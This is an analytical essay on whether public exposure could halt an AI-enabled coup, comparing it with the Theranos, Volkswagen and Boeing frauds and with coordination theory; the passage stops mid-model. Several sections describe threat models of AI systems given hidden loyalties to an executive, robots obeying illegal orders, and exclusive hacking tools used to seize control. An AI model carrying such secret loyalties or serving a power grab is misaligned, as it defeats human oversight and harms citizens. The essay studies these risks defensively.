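# Would public exposure stop an AI-backed power grab, as it stopped corporate frauds?

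## The question, and what counts as stopping a power grab

Public exposure has brought down some large corporate frauds and curbed others. It destroyed the blood-testing company Theranos and forced Volkswagen and Boeing into recalls and settlements. A fraud works only while people believe something false, so exposure removes the belief it depends on. In a power grab, a person or small group takes control of a state, or gains comparable power, without legitimate authority. This may succeed even when people know about it, as long as they can't prevent it. Soldiers who seize a capital, for example, often announce the coup over the radio themselves.

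*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI systems, cites Theranos, Volkswagen and the energy company Enron as precedents for the danger of unaccountable executives at AI companies. The comparison seems fair as evidence that such executives can be tempted into wrongdoing. But those frauds came to light, and the companies then collapsed or paid heavily. It is not obvious that exposure would have a similar effect on people using very capable AI to seize a state.

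The philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) drew the underlying distinction, between power and violence, in *Reflections on Violence*. Power is people acting together and always needs numbers, while violence relies on instruments and can, up to a point, manage without numbers. Governments nearly always have better weapons than their subjects, but on Arendt's account this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop obeying, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Arendt concluded that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. She allowed that robot soldiers might be an exception, since they might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. The essay also repeats a forecast that such robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very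 few years. More than half a century later they have not, which is a reason for caution about dates but does not affect the logic of the exception.

### What counts as a halt

Exposure means that evidence of the wrongdoing becomes public, whether through an insider, a journalist, a regulator or an accident. It does not imply that anyone believes the evidence or acts on it.

A scheme is halted only if the wrongdoers fail to get, or fail to keep, what they sought. If a general's plot leaks and he waits six months before taking the capital anyway, the leak has only delayed him. If an AI company finds a hidden loyalty in one of its models and retrains it, the company has corrected the model, but the scheme continues if the executive who ordered the tampering keeps the same access. A court that convicts a former dictator who ruled for twenty years has punished him but hasn't halted his power grab.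 Delay, correction and punishment can still be worth having for other reasons.

Stopping a power grab also means stopping a particular attempt, not keeping its leader out of power for good. Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela therefore counts as stopped, even though he won the presidency in the 1998 election after his release from prison.

The word "keep" needs a time limit. The sensible test is whether the wrongdoers lost what they took before they had secured it against the people who might take it back. One convention in the study of coups counts an attempt as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days. That is too short for judging exposure, because a junta that collapsed in its second week would count as a success even though it lost the power it wanted. With no limit at all, even a ruler who held power until death would count as having failed to keep it.

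Those people have a chance because a scheme depends on things that others can withhold, such as money, labour, permission or obedience. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that illegitimate power grabs have required "many hands": soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, the power grab becomes difficult or impossible. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and coups, gives an example from Ghana in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers had taken power there but still needed other people to make the country function, and dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that they ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government.

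The extreme case is decisive capability, which means AI-based power so great that no feasible refusal or resistance by others would defeat its holder. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, starts from a definition of power adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Decisive capability is the upper limit of power in this sense. It resembles what the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in military and intelligence AI large enough to neutralise an adversary's deterrent and defences, but decisive capability must also work at home, against strikes and mutinies.

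A plotter has decisive capability in the strict sense only if others could not stop the plot even by acting against it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argues that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of an automated army, provided that the other nine tenths do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Such a plotter could well win, but would not have decisive capability, because the other nine tenths could defeat the loyal tenth. If exposure led commanders to change the passive machines' instructions in time, the plot would fail.

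### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

An AI-enabled coup is a power grab in which AI systems do work that once needed many willing people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three things that would raise the risk, and each affects exposure differently.

One route to a power grab is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, tension with a rival power is rising and an army buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Very little of this is secret. In a companion scenario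 from Forethought, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first. The press protests, officials resign, the courts permit the change, and the president goes ahead. The scenario is invented and does not show how a real country would react, but it coherently describes a power grab that advances in full public view.

Another is a secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. For example, the head of an AI company could replace the firm's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the army would buy robots that pass every security test but answer to the executive.

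This version of a coup most resembles a fraud, because it works only while the army believes something false about its own equipment. An army that learned the truth before the robots moved could switch them off or refuse to deploy them. But the evidence would be hard to get. The executive in the example has no human accomplices who might talk, and outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. In 2025 Forethought judged that the deception developers could then train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover, and that a prominent system would be very hard to corrupt unnoticed. *AI Integrity* likewise places sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder attacks to carry out, but warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation to try such an attack during a sudden jump in capabilities.

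The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. For example, a president and a few senior officials might keep the most advanced hacking tools to themselves on national security grounds while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses the tools to break into the robots' control systems, disables some, and imposes martial law with the rest. Everyone can see what has happened, but nobody else has comparable tools. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse, because a leader with the best AI can use it to plant loyalties in other AI systems that no outsider can find.

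Forethought stated repeatedly that all of this concerns AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. It meant systems that surpass the top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. As of December 2026, AI is part of the way there. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which also have stronger models than those they have released. But no state has an army that could fight without human soldiers.

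Exclusive access therefore looks closer to the present than a robot army does, and at least one writer thinks it has already arrived. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding security flaws with AI in which a small coalition of organisations controls access to powerful capabilities. The post accepts that the intentions appear genuine, but argues that the risk factor requires only exclusive access, not malice. That is true, but Forethought itself recommended giving strong hacking capabilities first to those who secure critical systems, with several parties overseeing them, because the danger is greatest when a single actor has such capabilities. A coalition is much safer than a single actor if its members do monitor one another.

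### Who might try it, and in what stages

According to Forethought, the people most likely to attempt an AI-backed power grab are heads of AI companies or projects, heads of state, and military officials. A head of state already has lawful authority over soldiers and civil servants, and a respectable reason to demand that the AI systems replacing them obey. A senior officer commands force but has no legal claim to govern. The head of an AI company starts with neither force nor a legal claim, but may control how the systems behave before anyone else uses them, and can request unrestricted access to them in the name of productivity. Exposure is a greater threat to a company head, who is still subject to a government, than to a head of state, who may appoint or command many of the officials responsible for responding.

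With a head of state, it can also be hard to say when legitimate authority ends. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how a sitting leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step until no checks on the leader remain. An illegal move of this kind by a sitting leader against other parts of the state is usually called a self-coup. For such cases, Anthropic suggests asking whether people widely recognise the methods as fair, whether elections, courts and the press can still check the result, and whether the leader acts openly or relies on concealment. Secrecy is often a sign that something is wrong, but the last question is the weakest guide because a leader can also dismantle a constitution in public.

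A power grab passes through preparation, seizure and consolidation. During preparation, the wrongdoers collect what they will need, such as access to AI systems, loyal machines, friendly officers or a legal pretext. During the seizure, they use these to displace whoever holds authority. During consolidation, they make the result last by removing rivals and replacing people who might later change their minds. The seizure may take a night in a military coup, but in a self-coup the stages overlap. Venezuela, for example, had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it came under authoritarian rule, and observers could not agree on a single date when that happened.

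Coups have failed at every stage. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 1,161 events: 281 conspiracies, 408 attempts and 472 realised coups. Of the plots that got as far as an attempt, a little over half succeeded. The dataset probably undercounts plots that died in preparation, since a conspiracy that its members quietly dropped would leave no trace. The figures also come from a world in which every plotter needed human soldiers, and we can't tell from the totals alone how often exposure caused the failures.

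Stead and Hobbs divide the subject differently, into the acquisition of power, the disempowerment of the majority, and structural entrenchment. These are conditions an outcome must meet to count as an extreme concentration of power, and an economic monopoly could meet them without a coup. But their account of entrenchment, as an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, also describes a completed consolidation well. By then exposure can do little more than inform people of what happened to them. The point of no return is the moment after which exposure can no longer lead to a halt. It may come long before consolidation is complete, perhaps while the wrongdoers are still preparing, if loyal machines are already in place and nobody can switch them off.

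### The questions to ask of any case

Someone judging whether exposure would stop a particular scheme can work through five questions. The order matters because a bad enough answer to an early question makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. Whom do the wrongdoers still need? The answer should name people and what they could withhold, at the stage the scheme has reached. If AI has replaced all of them and the wrongdoers hold decisive capability, exposure will not produce a halt.
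2. Can those people act? A court may have every legal power and nobody to carry out its orders. An engineer whose work is essential today may find tomorrow that the company has cancelled his access.
3. Will they act together? A soldier who refuses alone goes to prison, and the coup continues without him. The same refusal by most of an army ends it.
4. Will they believe the evidence? A hidden loyalty in an AI system is a technical finding that few people can check for themselves, and the accused may own the best tools of persuasion in the country.
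5. Is there time? People need days or months to examine evidence, agree on a response and carry it out, and they have to finish before the point of no return.

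## Whose trust the frauds needed: Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing

Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing all misled people whose cooperation they needed, and in each case the truth came out. Only Theranos collapsed. Volkswagen and Boeing each lost more than $20 billion but remain among the largest manufacturers in their industries. Former employees did much to expose Theranos, but exposing Volkswagen took road tests by outside engineers, and regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX only after two had crashed.

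### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run hundreds of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens was hosting its testing centres. KQED's *For Theranos, the Bad News Keeps Coming* reports that some sceptical scientists asked for peer-reviewed studies months before the scandal and got no real answer.

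On 15 October 2015 The Wall Street Journal, citing former employees and internal emails, reported that Theranos had been using its own device for only 15 tests in December 2014. The company ran most of the others on ordinary machines from companies such as Siemens. Holmes went on television that evening to deny the story. She claimed to have sent the newspaper over 1,000 pages of documents proving it wrong (Primack, 2015, *The Theranos mess*). Readers with no access to the laboratory had little way to tell who was right, and two months later the company was still attacking the newspaper for relying on anonymous sources.

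Regulators could inspect the laboratory themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration had inspected Theranos in August and September, before the story appeared, and in late October it published reports that classed the company's blood vials as an uncleared medical device. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies American clinical laboratories, carried out the more damaging inspection. It completed its visit to the company's Californian laboratory on 20 November, partly in response to a complaint. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that one of the deficiencies put patients in immediate jeopardy. By July it had decided to revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for at least two years.

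Within ten days of the first article, Walgreens had stopped opening new Theranos centres, but it left the existing ones running. It closed all 40 of its centres in Arizona only in June 2016, according to the timeline in BioPharma Dive, after CMS had proposed sanctions and Theranos had voided or revised two years of results from its device. The newspaper's reporting made Walgreens cautious, but Walgreens probably would not have left without the official findings and Theranos's own corrections. Theranos shut its laboratories in October 2016, a little under a year after the first article.

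The company itself lasted another two years. In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US investment fraud, charged Theranos and Holmes with raising more than $700 million by deception. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the company told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its operations brought in little more than $100,000. Holmes settled without admitting the allegations and gave up majority voting control.

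Holmes could therefore outvote everyone else in the company for 29 months after the exposure. She did not resign as chief executive until June 2018 (Meyer, 2018, *‘We Are Now Out of Time.’ Theranos Is Finally Going to Dissolve*). But her control was of little use by then, because Theranos needed patients, a pharmacy chain, a laboratory certificate and new money, and her votes could not supply any of these.

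In September 2018 Theranos (2018) told its stockholders that it was dissolving. An investment bank had approached more than 80 possible buyers, and 17 had signed confidentiality agreements, but none had bought the company. Theranos owed its unsecured creditors at least $60 million and expected to have about $5 million in cash to share among them. A lender was to take the patents. Investors lost nearly $1 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Scandal-Ridden Theranos To Formally Dissolve Following Failed Bid* (2018).

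A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022, more than three years after Theranos had dissolved, so the conviction punished her for the fraud but played no part in stopping it. Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, reports that Holmes is expected to leave prison in August 2027.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, than the law allowed. This let the company sell "clean diesel" cars in the United States without the costs and compromises of meeting the standard.

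Researchers outside the company, rather than anyone inside it, brought this to light. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show how clean diesel could be, so it commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. In May 2014 the engineers reported that one car had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens, though the published report did not name the makes. The evidence had been published, but for more than a year almost nothing happened that the public could see.

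The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency did pursue it. Volkswagen's representatives told them that technical faults and unusual driving conditions had caused the results, and in December 2014 the company recalled cars to update their software. The Californian regulator tested updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. The regulators finally ended the evasion by threatening to withhold the certificate that every new model needs before it can be sold in the United States. They made it clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen had explained the results. The company admitted the cheating to them on 3 September 2015.

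The public learned of it on 18 September, when the Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. Within days Volkswagen disclosed that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, and its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned on 23 September. The publicity greatly increased the damage to Volkswagen, but by then the company had already confessed and regulators had uncovered the deception in private.

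In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in the United States, including about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay another $4.3 billion. The total cost worldwide eventually passed €30 billion. Yet in 2016, the first full year after the scandal broke, the group sold 10.3 million vehicles, more than any other carmaker.

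Europe had far more of the affected cars, about 8.5 million, but Volkswagen offered their owners a software update and no general buyback. In a 2020 settlement it agreed to pay some 260,000 German owners about €830 million, or roughly €3,200 each, while the American settlement allowed for about $20,000 a car. The comparison is rough because other German owners sued separately. But people on both continents had read the same news about the software, and most of the difference came from what American regulators and courts could force the company to do.

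### Boeing

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if regulators required such training. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about how MCAS worked. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of its training report, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it.

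On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Within two weeks pilots and journalists knew that MCAS existed and that Boeing had not told pilots about it. The FAA ordered airlines to remind crews how to respond to a fault, and the MAX kept flying. In December 2018 the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. That estimate became public only a year later.

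On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, the European Union the day after, and the United States on 13 March. Regulators acted because two new aircraft had crashed in similar ways within five months, not because they had proof that anyone had deceived the FAA. The pilots' incriminating messages reached the public that October. The FAA was among the last to act. Boeing sold aircraft all over the world, so it needed permission from governments over which it had much less influence than at home.

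The American grounding lasted twenty months. Boeing replaced its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019 and stopped building the MAX for several months in 2020. The crisis cost it more than $20 billion. When the FAA let the MAX fly again, in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator, so Boeing lost the advantage that the deception had secured.

The criminal case did much less. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the families of the dead $500 million, though many families also settled with Boeing separately. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop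 the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, further compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he did not agree that this served the public interest but had no power to refuse. Prosecutors tried only one Boeing employee, one of the two technical pilots, who was acquitted in 2022.

Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, its most since 2018.

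### From belief to working technology

Exposure halted all three deceptions, in the sense that the wrongdoers failed to keep what they sought. Theranos stopped selling its tests, Volkswagen largely abandoned diesel cars in the American market, and Boeing had to accept simulator training. But a power grab is better compared with the firm's whole position than with one deception, because a person seizing a state can still succeed after a particular lie fails. Exposure destroyed Theranos as a firm, but only hurt Volkswagen and Boeing.

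The firms differed in how much they had left once people stopped believing the false claim. Exposure takes less power from a firm the more that power rests on technology that works. More than 80 potential buyers had the chance to look at Theranos, and none found anything worth paying for. Volkswagen's cars still drove after their owners learned about the emissions. Boeing's MAX was dangerous, but engineers could fix it, and airlines still wanted it.

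The same holds for AI. Suppose the head of an AI company frightens a government into concessions by claiming to have a hacking system that can disable its army's robots. A leaked memo showing that the system does not exist would end the threat, as exposure ended Elizabeth Holmes's fraud at Theranos. But a memo confirming that the system exists would make the threat more credible.

Three cases are not many, and they differ in other ways too. Volkswagen and Boeing were far larger than Theranos, and their governments had strong reasons to keep them in business. German politicians worried about jobs, and the Pentagon buys from Boeing. Airlines also had almost no alternative to Boeing, because Airbus was the only other large manufacturer and had orders for years ahead. Outsiders will tolerate a lot from a wrongdoer they depend on at least as much as it depends on them. This probably explains part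 of Boeing's survival, but the pattern remains, since Boeing was hard to replace because it could build airliners that worked.

A more serious complication is that technology can survive without the people who misused it. The telecommunications company WorldCom overstated its income by about $7.2 billion and filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Its network was real, and it kept carrying calls and data and eventually passed to Verizon. WorldCom's former chief executive could not keep the network from creditors, courts and police, and he went to prison. A working AI system would also survive exposure, and whether the plotters still controlled it would depend on whether anyone could take it from them.

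The two leaders whose boards could dismiss them left sooner after exposure. Winterkorn was gone five days after the notice of violation, and Muilenburg nine months after the second crash. Holmes held a majority of the votes and stayed for 32 months, although her company was much the weakest of the three. Someone who has already taken over a government has no board that could dismiss them.

### What larger samples show

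Economists usually use event studies to measure how much firms lose when their misconduct becomes public. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual change in the share price on the day the news breaks and the change that the market's movement would predict. They then subtract the fines and compensation the firm must pay from the resulting loss in the firm's market value. The remainder is the reputational loss, which is how much investors expect the firm to lose because other people will deal with it less, or on worse terms.

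Armour, Mayer and Polo applied this method to Britain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2015; journal version 2017). Britain suited the method because, between 2001 and early 2011, its financial regulators normally said nothing until an investigation was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. American cases tend to come out over several years, which makes it much harder to tell which piece of news moved the price. They began with 341 British enforcement cases and kept the 83 that involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then reduced the sample to 40 by dropping cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown, the firm had changed hands, or other news had broken at the same time.

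In 26 of these the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies or by delaying bad news to the market. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties, meaning people who did not trade with it. The average results, as percentages of the firm's market value, were very different between the two groups.

| | Customers or investors wronged (26 cases) | Third parties wronged (14 cases) |
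|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reputational effect | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The small gains in the right-hand column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. So firms that had wronged outsiders paid somewhat larger fines, relative to their size, but their stock prices showed no detectable loss of reputation. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value and the fines 0.15%, which gives the paper's headline result that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines. The ratio is closer to five if compensation is added to the fines.

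Forty cases is a small sample, and fourteen is very small. When Armour and colleagues restored most of the cases they had dropped, for a total of 80, the average fall for wrongs against customers or investors shrank to 1.32%, but third-party cases still showed no loss. They also checked whether investors were only reacting to the profits the firm would lose by ending the misconduct. The reputational loss was no larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, which counts against that explanation.

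Exposure does much more damage to firms that falsify their accounts, because investors are the direct victims. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 actions that American federal authorities began for this offence between 1978 and 2002. For the 384 firms with enough data, announcements about the case cut market value by 38% on average. Only about 9% of that loss came from fines and lawsuits. Another quarter came from shares falling to what they would have been worth with honest accounts. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

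By these proportions, an exposed firm lost about four dollars for every dollar by which it had inflated its value. One of the four was the inflation itself, and most of the rest was lost because investors expected lenders, suppliers and customers to treat the firm differently from then on. A firm with a real business can therefore lose much more than its lie was worth if it has to keep dealing with people who now distrust it. Losses were also larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning understandings that no court would enforce, as one would expect if the penalty works through a firm's dependence on others.

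The penalty also came quickly. Firms lost an average of 25% of their value on the day of the first news of trouble, which usually came before any public sign of government action. The official process then took more than four years on average, and 190 of the 384 firms failed or left the stock market before it ended. Leaving the market does not always mean ruin, but Theranos's fate seems fairly common among firms that deceive their investors. Still, about half of the firms survived as independent companies, even though the conditions for exposure were about as favourable as they get. In these studies, reputational loss is whatever remains after the researchers subtract everything they can measure, so in this one it includes burdens such as the time managers spend on the investigation.

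Pollution differs from these frauds in that its victims mostly live near the factory and buy nothing from it. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluting firms lost market value, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average. The loss was larger where the eventual fine or damage award was larger, whatever type of harm the firm had done, so investors seem to have been estimating the fine. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result, and also found no significant reputational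 penalty in more recent data.

Volkswagen does not fit neatly into either group. Its exhaust harmed strangers, but it had also lied to its customers, and most of the money in the main US settlement went to them. Boeing's 2021 agreement set aside more than three times as much for its airline customers as for the families of the people who died.

### Why citizens resemble third parties

A reputational penalty works when a firm needs the people it has wronged. A cheated investor can refuse to invest again, and a cheated customer can buy elsewhere. Neither has to be brave or public-spirited to do this, because it is in their own interest. Someone living downwind of a polluting factory has nothing to withhold from its owner and can only ask the authorities to act.

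The victims of an AI-backed power grab would mostly be like the people who breathed the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars. A voter whose election no longer counts has no contract with the plotters to cancel. The people who supply the plotters with computer chips, electricity or engineering work may lose little at first and may even profit. When a business harms third parties, the remedy is official punishment. The same three economists argue, in VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, that regulators should impose much heavier penalties in these cases because the market will not punish the firm. That is sensible advice about banks, but it relies on an enforcer the wrongdoer does not control. Volkswagen could not appoint the head of the California Air Resources Board, whereas the plotters in a power grab are trying to capture the courts, police and army.

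The most important limit of the comparison is that citizens have not been third parties in most coups so far. New regimes have needed citizens' work and obedience, as the soldiers who took power in Ghana found. Citizens become third parties only as AI takes over their work, and it may take over some kinds long before others. Robots could replace mutinous soldiers while the country still needed human nurses and electricians.

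Secret loyalties are another exception. An army that unknowingly buys disloyal robots is a deceived customer, much like Walgreens, so the evidence on fraud applies fairly directly to this case.

The studies also cover fairly minor wrongs. Half of the 14 third-party cases in Britain were failures to report transactions properly, and another four were lapses in controls against money laundering. The public would probably react more strongly to a coup than shareholders did to these failures. Share prices also reflect only what investors expect a firm to earn, so they would not respond to a general strike or a mutiny until it began to threaten profits. Still, there is little sign that investors, at least, will give up much for strangers. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) found that shareholders sold some of their holdings after environmental and social scandals, but relatively little.

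Finally, the suppliers of a power grab have more to fear than the suppliers of a polluter. A banker can lend to a chemical company whose factory is hundreds of miles away and never breathe its fumes. A general, or an AI company's investor or customer, may have to live under the regime he helped create, with no court to protect him if he falls out of favour. Once he understands the plan, he has a selfish reason to withdraw, much as a cheated customer does. The plotters can weaken that reason by promising him a place in the new order, but he has to judge whether people who are breaking their other promises will keep this one.

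## How public knowledge turns into resistance

A general with a selfish reason to abandon a plot will usually keep quiet until he thinks other generals will abandon it too. Civil servants, engineers and potential demonstrators wait for one another in the same way. Exposure may give each of them a reason to resist, but whether they act depends on what they expect others to do.

### Knowing what others know

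*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) describes coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in a joint action only if others do. An anti-government protest is an example, because the police can't easily arrest a very large crowd. Someone who hears a call to protest needs to know that others heard it too. Because they are making the same calculation, she also needs to know that they know she heard it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit.

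Chwe gives the example of two colleagues separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both, and each would like to go, but only with the other. If both hear the shout but neither can see whether the other did, they may both stay on the bus, even though each knew about the invitation and wanted to accept it.

In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the psychologist Steven Pinker uses the story of the emperor's new clothes to make the same point. Everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. When the child says so aloud, everyone learns that everyone else knows it too, and deference turns into ridicule. Pinker thinks a dictator's subjects are often like the crowd before the child speaks. Each may know that the regime is cruel and corrupt, and suspect that the neighbours agree, but not be sure enough to risk protesting alone.

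Some experimental evidence supports this. In an article for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, Chwe describes a study by Arias of a soap opera about violence against women. Attitudes changed among villagers who heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings, but did not change significantly among people who listened at home on a CD player. Changing an attitude is very different from confronting an army, and villagers who listen together can also discuss the programme afterwards, which might explain part of the effect.

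The economist Tyler Cowen opened Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025) by asking how important it is to reason through layers of "she knows that I know". Pinker says in the Mounk interview that people don't need to work through these endless layers, because they grasp them all at once when they see something happen and see others watching it. That seems right for a crowd in a square, but it is less convincing for a leaked report on how an AI company trained its models, which people would read alone, if at all. Chwe adds that people must also know how others will understand a message. A technical finding could be on every front page without meeting this condition, because few readers would know what their neighbours made of it.

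### Opposition that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran used a related idea to explain why regimes can look solid until shortly before they fall. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, he argued that people under such regimes hide what they want because honesty is dangerous, which he called preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join.

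Kuran's example has ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests regardless, but that is only 10 per cent of the group, so nobody else joins. If something angers the second person and her threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins too. That makes 20 per cent, which brings out the third person, who brings out the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

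If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the protest would have stopped at two people. Before the second person lost her temper, the two societies would have looked identical, with one protester in each. Even the secret police could not have told them apart, because people hide their thresholds from the police above all. The same disclosure might therefore topple one government and have little effect on another that looks the same. When there is no visible dissent, it would be rash to assume either that a power grab has support or that hidden opponents are waiting for a signal.

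### What soldiers expect of other soldiers

Soldiers face this problem in its sharpest form. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to do whatever he expects the others to do. Few officers want to fire on their colleagues, and none wants to be on the losing side, so they join whoever looks likely to win, even if they would have preferred the other side. Singh rejects the views that coups are small battles, which the stronger side wins, and that they resemble elections, which the more popular side wins.

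This is why plotters rush to the radio station. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that on Singh's account they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, not to justify themselves. If enough officers believe this, it becomes true. As Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, "a coup has to appear to be inevitable." Plotters can also use silence to create this impression. Tom Davidson, in the AXRP interview, describes a tactic from Singh's book in which they gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that it must be true.

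Such a coup is public anyway, so further news matters for what it implies about other soldiers. A leak showing that the plotters are a dozen isolated colonels would probably make the coup fail, but one showing that half the general staff is involved might persuade the other half to join.

Singh also argues that civilians have little effect on whether a coup succeeds. Writing for Good Authority after an apparent coup in Lesotho in 2014, he said that most attempts are over before civilians can mobilise, and that plotters give little thought to the public's reaction. Coups were no less likely to succeed in countries where one would expect the government to be popular, such as democracies and fast-growing economies. But this evidence is indirect, because continuous polling does not exist for most of these countries and periods, and economic growth is a crude measure of a government's popularity.

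Some coups fit the theory badly. Orbach points out that in Turkey in 2016, the rebels took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation. But President Erdoğan was still free and could reach the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz raises a different problem in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the information that officers received, but officers loyal to the government still arrested them, which suggests that some soldiers care about more than being on the winning side.

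Singh seems right about how officers decide but too dismissive of civilians. A crowd around a tank shows soldiers that victory will mean shooting people, and that other units may refuse. Orbach's account of Moscow in 1991 supports this. The plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people persuaded almost everyone that soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey, and called off the attack on the parliament.

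### The regime-change game

Economists have a standard model of such situations, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed to study currency attacks. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a simple version that applies equally well to political resistance.

A very large number of people each decide, at the same moment, whether to resist. Someone who stays at home gets 0. Someone who resists loses c, a number between 0 and 1, but gains 1 if the power grab fails. A person will therefore resist if she thinks the chance that the power grab fails is at least c.

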